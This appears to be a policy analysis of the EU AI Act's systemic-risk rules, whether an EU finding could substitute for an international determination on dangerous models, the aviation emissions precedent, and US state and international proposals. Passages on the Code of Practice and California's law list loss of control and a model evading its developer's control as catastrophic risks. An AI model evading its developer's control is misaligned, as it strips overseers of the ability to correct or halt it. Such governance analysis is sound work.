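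The companies said they were being cautious. Apple said the Digital Markets Act would require it to open its phones to rival AI services in ways that would endanger users' security. Meta cited privacy law. Oona Lagercrantz, who reviewed several of these cases for CEPA, noted that most of the products eventually reached the EU, including Apple's AI features on Macs and OpenAI's voice mode. Vera Jourová, then an EU commissioner, did not mind waiting a few months if the result was a better product.

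Some evidence does suggest that Meta withheld models to put pressure on the EU. In September 2024, while keeping its multimodal models from European companies, Meta drafted an open letter calling on the EU to loosen its privacy rules. More than 50 companies signed, including Ericsson, Klarna and Spotify. The Llama licence also fits this explanation, because it restricted European developers, who could complain to Brussels, but let ordinary Europeans use the models inside American products. If Meta was concerned only about Europeans' personal data, it is not obvious why it would accept an app from Boston but not the same app from Lyon. Meta may have thought that licensing a European company directly carried more legal risk, but it does not say so in its published answers.

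On the whole, caution explains more of the delays than a wish to embarrass Brussels. ChatGPT was blocked in Italy in 2023 after regulators intervened, and Google postponed its Bard chatbot after the Irish privacy regulator raised concerns. Caution would also explain GovAI's finding that image, sound and video models had more trouble than text models, since photographs and recordings of people raise harder privacy questions. A company that wanted to embarrass Brussels would do better to withhold its most popular text chatbot. Anthropic delayed Claude 3 Opus on the web without any comparable public campaign against EU law.

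The timing in 2026 is perhaps the strongest evidence against a general pressure campaign. EU lawmakers negotiated the Digital Omnibus in the first half of the year, so AI companies had a strong incentive to show them what Europe could lose. Yet none of the four companies in GovAI's study delayed a public model in the first five months.

A company can delay a model both out of caution and to gain leverage. Its lawyers may recommend waiting for a regulator's answer while its lobbyists use the wait to ask for a different law. If caution is the main reason, delays should shrink again over the next few years, once the AI Office has decided a few cases and companies know what it expects. If companies are using access as leverage, delays should cluster around votes and fines, whatever the AI Office says about the rules.

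## Whether an EU finding can stand in for an international one

No international body can rule that an AI model has become too dangerous to leave to its developer. The EU has a law that sorts models by capability, an office that can test them and courts that can review the office's decisions. Governments that want limits on the most capable models might therefore rely on an EU finding instead of an international determination, which is a finding that several states accept as binding on themselves and their companies. Relying on the EU could spare these governments years of treaty negotiations.

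The argument for this substitution has five premises:

1. The EU test identifies the capability that matters.
2. The test reaches every developer that might build a model with that capability.
3. The consequences of a finding apply worldwide.
4. Other states accept the finding.
5. The finding comes in time.

An EU finding is a good substitute for an international one only if the EU's test is quick, accurate and covers every laboratory that matters.

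### Does the EU test measure danger?

The Act compares a model with the most advanced ones. This shows whether the model is among the most advanced, but it doesn't measure how dangerous those models are.

The Act's test is, roughly, whether a model is at least as capable at some harmful task as the best models at the time. An international determination would depend on whether the model is capable enough at that task to endanger the public. The Act's threshold rises whenever a developer releases a better model, while the international threshold would change only if society became easier or harder to harm.

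Suppose governments agreed that a model is dangerous once it can break into 50 of 100 well-defended test networks without human help. If this year's best model breaks into 20, it belongs in the EU's systemic-risk class, although it is far below the agreed level. Suppose that three years later the best model breaks into 90 and a smaller laboratory's model breaks into 60. The smaller laboratory's model is dangerous by the agreed standard but does not match the most advanced. If the laboratory trained it with fewer than 10^25 operations, the EU's compute presumption would not apply either.

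The Commission's power to raise the compute threshold could create a similar gap. Raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 would end the presumption for future models between those figures, even if they could do as much harm as earlier models that the presumption had covered.

A defender of the EU test can answer that new dangers usually appear first in the best models, so a regulator should look there. The fixed compute threshold also covers many models that are no longer among the best. Once a model is classified, its provider must test it for particular risks, and the AI Office can run its own evaluation. If that evaluation showed that the model could shut down a power grid, it would be a finding of danger in the full sense.

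This is a good answer, but it means the finding that might stand in for an international one would be the result of an evaluation under Article 92 rather than a classification. There is no public sign that the AI Office has completed such an evaluation.

An international body would also find it hard to set D. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account on the OECD's AI site of discussions around the 2025 AI Action Summit, compares AI with aviation. The US regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing have a probability below one in a billion per flight-hour. Participants thought a similar figure for AI would be hard to set because the models are new, change constantly and have many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when regulators began to discuss thresholds for it.

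At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on AI risk. According to Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds*, they recognised that they had a role in identifying the thresholds at which risks would be severe without mitigation. They do not appear to have agreed on any thresholds since. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 16 companies promised at the same summit to set their own.

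### Risk tiers that providers write themselves

The Code of Practice comes closer to an absolute test than the Act does. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the signatory normally defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

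The tiers measure danger, but each company writes its own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published such tiers by 2025, and their tiers for AI that speeds up AI research show how much the definitions differ:

| Company | A model reaches the tier when |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | it helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
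| Anthropic | it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company |
| Google DeepMind | its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, for example twice as fast |

OpenAI's tier is based on whether a model helps existing staff, Anthropic's on whether it replaces a job, and Google DeepMind's on how fast the whole enterprise moves. A model could reach one of these tiers without reaching the other two, so a foreign government that learned only that a company's model had "crossed a tier" would not know what the model could do.

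Companies also choose how to count results. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained to refuse dangerous requests. When the model refused a task during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 30 and fails 30. It scores 70 under OpenAI's rule and 40 if refusals count as failures, so it would reach a tier set at 50 only under OpenAI's rule. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, but another company could make the opposite choice and still describe its method as sound.

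The argument for letting providers set their own tiers is that they know their models best and can revise the tiers as the science improves. The Commission can also ask a signatory to justify its choices. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that it can compare companies. That would help other governments interpret a European finding, but they would still have to agree on which tier should trigger action.

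### Which developers does the EU reach?

The systemic-risk rules cover models on the EU market. The largest American developers all sell in Europe, and several Chinese ones have filed training summaries there, so developers' location is a weak reason to doubt the EU's influence. Some members of the European Parliament nonetheless doubted in September 2026 that the EU could shape the AI race at all, because most leading developers are based elsewhere, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told European Newsroom that the Commission had sent information requests to some Chinese companies as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic.

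Developers with no product in Europe leave a more serious gap. Such a developer might be a start-up that sells only in its home country, a company that has withdrawn from Europe, a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own staff, or a government. The Act excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and a model that an army builds for itself would probably never reach the market anyway.

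An international agreement might leave out military models too, because few governments would let foreign inspectors examine them. But it could cover a civilian laboratory based on what it trains, regardless of where it sells. The EU rules reach most of the developers that matter today, largely because those developers want European customers. To stand in for an international finding, an EU finding would also have to apply to developers that do not want European customers.

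### What an EU finding can stop

Much of the safety work that classification requires benefits people outside Europe, because developers generally offer the same model everywhere. The Commission itself can do no more than end the model's sale in the EU and fine the provider.

| Measure | Effect in the EU | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The provider must carry out the systemic-risk duties | The safety work usually covers the same model |
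| Order to withdraw the model | Sales stop | Sales, internal use and training can continue |
| Fine | The provider pays, if the Commission can collect | The provider loses money but keeps the model |
| International determination | Whatever the participating states agreed | Each participating state applies it at home, to training too if they so agreed |

Nothing in this list lets the Commission halt a training run in California or Hangzhou. Under Article 93, it could ask a provider to reduce a risk that comes from development, and the provider might pause training in response. But a provider that chose to give up its European sales could keep training.

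The Code goes further on paper. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. A company that kept this promise would stop training an unacceptably dangerous model everywhere, giving the EU a worldwide result through a voluntary commitment. However, the company makes the judgement, and it can leave the Code. The laboratories most likely to continue despite high risks are also the least likely to sign.

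### A laboratory with no European sales

Suppose a laboratory in Nevada trains a new model with 2 × 10^26 operations, from a pre-training run used for no other model. In March its engineers find that the model can break into well-defended power companies without human help, a capability that would pass any threshold governments are likely to set. The laboratory sells an older product to American customers and has no customers in Europe. It keeps the new model in-house and runs thousands of copies in Nevada to write software and design a successor.

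The AI Office receives no notification, because the laboratory has not placed the model on the EU market and does not intend to. The Office has no clear basis for demanding the test results or evaluating the model, and it cannot withdraw the model from the market. If the Office learned of the model from a whistleblower, it could warn other governments, but the warning would have no legal force.

Suppose the laboratory had sold one small version of the model, from the same pre-training run, to a single customer in Lisbon. The Commission's guidelines treat both versions as one model, so the AI Office would have a good argument that the Act covers the version in Nevada. Yet the sale would not change how dangerous the model is or why other governments would want to know about it.

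This laboratory differs from today's market leaders. Training at this scale costs so much that a developer will normally want European revenue, and a company that sells older models in Europe gives the AI Office some leverage and a reason to ask questions. But an EU finding can stand in for an international one only if the EU can also reach the exceptions, and a developer that expects trouble from regulators has a reason to avoid the European market. The period before release may also be when other governments most need a warning, since a warning then can give them time to strengthen their defences.

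### Would other governments accept it?

A European Commission decision has no legal force in the United States or China, but other states could choose to follow it. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein already adopt most EU single-market law through the European Economic Area, and any country could pass its own law banning the sale of models withdrawn in Europe.

The United States is unlikely to do so soon. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). China has also rejected calls to slow down. Even Americans who want stronger safeguards do not necessarily look to the EU for them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a post that month calling for slower development and outside evaluators. The post did not mention Europe, although EU law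 already required some of what he proposed (Constantin, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, 2026).

Governments sometimes act on one another's findings even when no treaty obliges them to. In March 2019, the day after the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, China's aviation regulator ordered Chinese airlines to ground the plane. The EU's regulator followed a day later and the American one a day after that. If the AI Office showed that a model could shut down a power grid, other governments might react as quickly, because their own grids would be at risk.

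Foreign regulators would need to see the evidence before accepting an EU finding. Two crashes of a new aircraft were public and easy to understand, while an evaluation of an AI model depends on confidential access and disputed methods. Article 78 of the Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. A network of such agreements would probably do more to win acceptance of EU findings than any further European legislation.

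The Boeing case also shows the limits of having other countries accept a finding. Regulators grounded the plane, but Boeing kept building it until January 2020. Even if every other country followed an EU order to withdraw a model, the developer's home government would still decide whether training could continue.

### Would it come in time?

Classification can happen very early, because the duty to notify the Commission can arise before training ends, when no one can yet test the finished model. An international body that waited for proof of a dangerous capability would act later.

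A finding of actual danger takes much longer. In early December 2026 the AI Office was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents the companies had already disclosed. Virkkunen told European Newsroom that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly difficult to evaluate, and that proper tests need skilled people, experience and time. The office has few evaluators, and developers do not always give governments early access. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it.

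The whole argument faces a difficulty because the early European finding is based on compute and gives little evidence of danger, while the finding that would establish danger may come after the developer has built a successor. An early, rough finding is more useful than a late, exact one for some purposes, such as helping governments decide which laboratories to watch. But it would be a weak basis for telling a foreign company to stop training, and that kind of decision might be why an international determination is needed in the first place.

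The argument that an EU finding can stand in for an international one therefore fails as a whole, most clearly on worldwide consequences and on laboratories that avoid Europe. Better testing by the AI Office would not fix either problem. But a measure that starts in one jurisdiction can become a shared one, and the EU has tried to bring this about before with aircraft emissions.

### The aviation emissions case

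In 2008 the EU decided to bring aviation into its emissions trading system, under which companies must hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. UN talks on aviation emissions had produced little since 1997. From 1 January 2012, the system covered nearly every flight that took off from or landed at an EU airport, whatever the airline's nationality, and counted emissions from the whole flight. In the airlines' example, a plane from San Francisco to London produced 9% of its emissions in EU airspace and the rest over the United States, Canada and the high seas.

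The immediate cost was modest because airlines would get 85% of the 2012 permits free. An airline that handed in too few permits faced a fine of €100 per missing tonne and, as a last resort, a ban on flying in the EU. The law also let the Commission exempt flights arriving from a country that took equivalent measures.

The Air Transport Association of America and three American airlines challenged the law in London, and the High Court referred the case to the Court of Justice. The challengers argued that the EU was regulating conduct in other countries' airspace and over the high seas, and charging an unlawful tax on fuel.

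The Court of Justice upheld the law in *ATAA* in December 2011. It held that the system applied to an aircraft only because the aircraft was at an EU airport, where the EU has full jurisdiction over it. The court ruled that the EU could require commercial flights to follow its rules as a condition of entering its territory, and that it could take account of pollution that began elsewhere. It also held that the system was not a fuel tax, because the cost depended on the market price of permits and an airline might make a profit by selling spare ones. It did not test the law against the Chicago Convention, the main UN aviation treaty, because the EU is not a party to it.

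The court's reasoning suits the AI Act well. A developer that supplies a model in Europe resembles an airline that lands there, and training in California resembles the part of the flight over Canada. The comparison is weaker for a model that never reaches Europe, because the court relied entirely on the aircraft arriving in or departing from Europe.

Foreign governments continued to oppose the system after the court upheld it. In February 2012 China barred its airlines from joining without government permission. Later that month more than 20 governments, including the United States, China, India and Russia, met in Moscow and agreed on a list of possible countermeasures. Airbus complained that China was holding up orders for its long-haul aircraft. In November 2012 President Obama signed a law that allowed the US transport secretary to forbid American airlines to comply.

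The Commission had already backed down on 12 November 2012, less than 11 months after the judgment, when it proposed to "stop the clock" for flights between Europe and the rest of the world. The EU kept the rules for flights within Europe, including those by foreign airlines. Lawmakers meant the pause to give the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, time to agree on a global scheme. They have extended it several times, most recently to the end of 2026.

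ICAO's members agreed in 2013 to design a scheme and adopted it, under the name CORSIA, in October 2016. It requires airlines to buy offsets, which are credits for emission cuts elsewhere, to cover emissions above a baseline. From 2024 the baseline is 85% of emissions in 2019. If the flights in the scheme emitted 100 million tonnes in 2019 and emit 105 million now, airlines must offset 20 million. Under the EU system they would need permits for all 105 million, although they might get some free. Participation in CORSIA is voluntary until 2027, when it becomes mandatory for most countries with a large aviation industry.

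### Would AI follow the same path?

European pressure probably helped bring about CORSIA, though how much is debatable. ICAO had discussed the subject for years without result, but within a year of the EU's retreat it agreed to design a scheme. Many airlines also preferred one global scheme to a patchwork of national ones. The countries that had resisted the EU influenced CORSIA's design, which helps explain why it is weaker than the European system.

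If AI regulation took the same path, the EU could expect a shared rule that covered more countries and demanded less, but it might wait a long time for one. The UN agreement came eight years after the EU's aviation law, and participation will become mandatory just over 18 years after that law. A slow, partial deal still has some value for the climate, but it would be much less useful against a model that can already attack power grids.

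AI lacks two of the things that made the aviation deal possible: an established international agency and an agreed way to measure what is being regulated. ICAO already existed, with nearly every country as a member and long experience of technical standards. Airlines can calculate carbon dioxide from the fuel they burn, so governments argued about who should pay, not about whether an aircraft had emitted anything.

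In other respects the EU starts from a better position than it did with the aviation law. There are far fewer developers than airlines, and the largest ones already do much of the work that the Act requires. The aviation law united the United States, China, India and Russia against Europe, while many governments outside the EU now want international oversight of AI. The EU could also add an exemption to Chapter V for countries with equivalent measures, as the aviation law did. That would give other governments a reason to adopt comparable rules, since their companies would no longer have to satisfy two regulators.

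### Thresholds in California and New York

Two American states have adopted rules that resemble the European ones without any treaty. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations (presumption) | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Company size | Any | Main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Main duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
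| Link to the jurisdiction | Placing the model on the market | None stated; the law covers whoever trains a frontier model | Developing, deploying or operating the model in the state |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |

A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations is presumed to have systemic risk in the EU but falls below the threshold in both states. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have the full systemic-risk duties in the EU but only lighter ones in California, such as publishing basic information about the model and reporting critical incidents.

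California's law contains an absolute measure of harm that the AI Act lacks. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving one of a few causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. Compute, not this definition, determines which models the law covers. Large developers must publish the capability thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose such a risk, but they choose those thresholds themselves. The EU also leaves that judgment to the same companies.

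The state laws would partly cover the Nevada laboratory if it were in California and had enough revenue. Large developers there must assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and regularly send summaries to the state's emergency office. This duty comes from training the model, so it applies even to a developer with no outside customers. The office could not order the laboratory to stop, but at least one government would learn of the risks from the summaries.

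New York's law also shows how rules spread by imitation. The version the legislature passed in 2025 counted training costs and would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's law. California may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. A similar arrangement between California and the EU could let one incident report satisfy both, although neither has publicly proposed such an arrangement.

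### Current proposals for an international body

The most direct proposal came from Finland and Norway on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It also calls for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. At launch, it had signatories from 20 countries, including Finland and Norway, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. By October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) put the number at 20 countries in addition to Finland and Norway.

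The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

The statement does not specify the thresholds or who would decide that a model had crossed one. An EU evaluation could help without replacing an international decision. For example, the new institution could be required to call a meeting whenever a recognised national or regional regulator reported that a model had crossed an agreed threshold. The AI Office's report would then start the process, and the participating states would decide what followed. They would have to discuss the report but not accept it as binding, so this arrangement would be much easier to agree on.

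Nine governments and nine companies signed a second text in Paris on 9 November. The signatories this time included France, Japan, the UK, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) does not list the United States, China, the European Commission, Google or Meta among them. The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. That could make findings comparable across borders, which the differing risk tiers now prevent.

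The developers that signed also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". Those are the parts of a developer's work that EU market rules reach least well. But the declaration has no enforcement procedure and doesn't specify who can require a shutdown.

Canada wants a Technology Stability Board. The name echoes that of the Financial Stability Board, which Prime Minister Mark Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 countries set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009 after the financial crisis, and it cannot bind states. Each year it publishes a list of about 30 banks whose failure could threaten the world financial system, and national regulators then make those banks hold more capital.

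If the new board worked the same way, it could list the most dangerous models and leave each government to regulate them at home. The banking list also shows that a relative test can support an international finding, since it scores banks largely by their share of worldwide banking activity. But banks need licences from the governments that sit on the financial board, and those governments had just paid for a crisis when the list began. The AI board would depend on the United States and China applying its list to their own companies.

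Canada has not published a detailed design, and its progress seems slow. In September, AI minister Evan Solomon said he had discussed an organisation with international counterparts (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Carney and Xi Jinping met on 17 November and agreed to strengthen cooperation, but the Canadian account named no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). On 3 December, Solomon said a board was needed very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

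The EU is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. European Council President António Costa told the General Assembly in September that the UN should have a "central role" in setting global AI standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). The EU renewed its efforts after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections in November. Uuk relays a Financial Times report that Brussels hopes a weakened Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make a deal more likely. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. Congress can pass laws and hold hearings, but the president conducts negotiations and can veto bills, so the new majority cannot by itself bring the United States into negotiations.

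In June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a smaller group, a US-led coalition, to set AI rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Such a coalition would include the US government, which, unlike the EU, has direct power over the largest American laboratories. It would have less influence over Chinese developers, and European regulators would have to accept American findings rather than have their own accepted by the US.

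The next opportunity is probably the G20, whose members include the United States, China and the EU. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.
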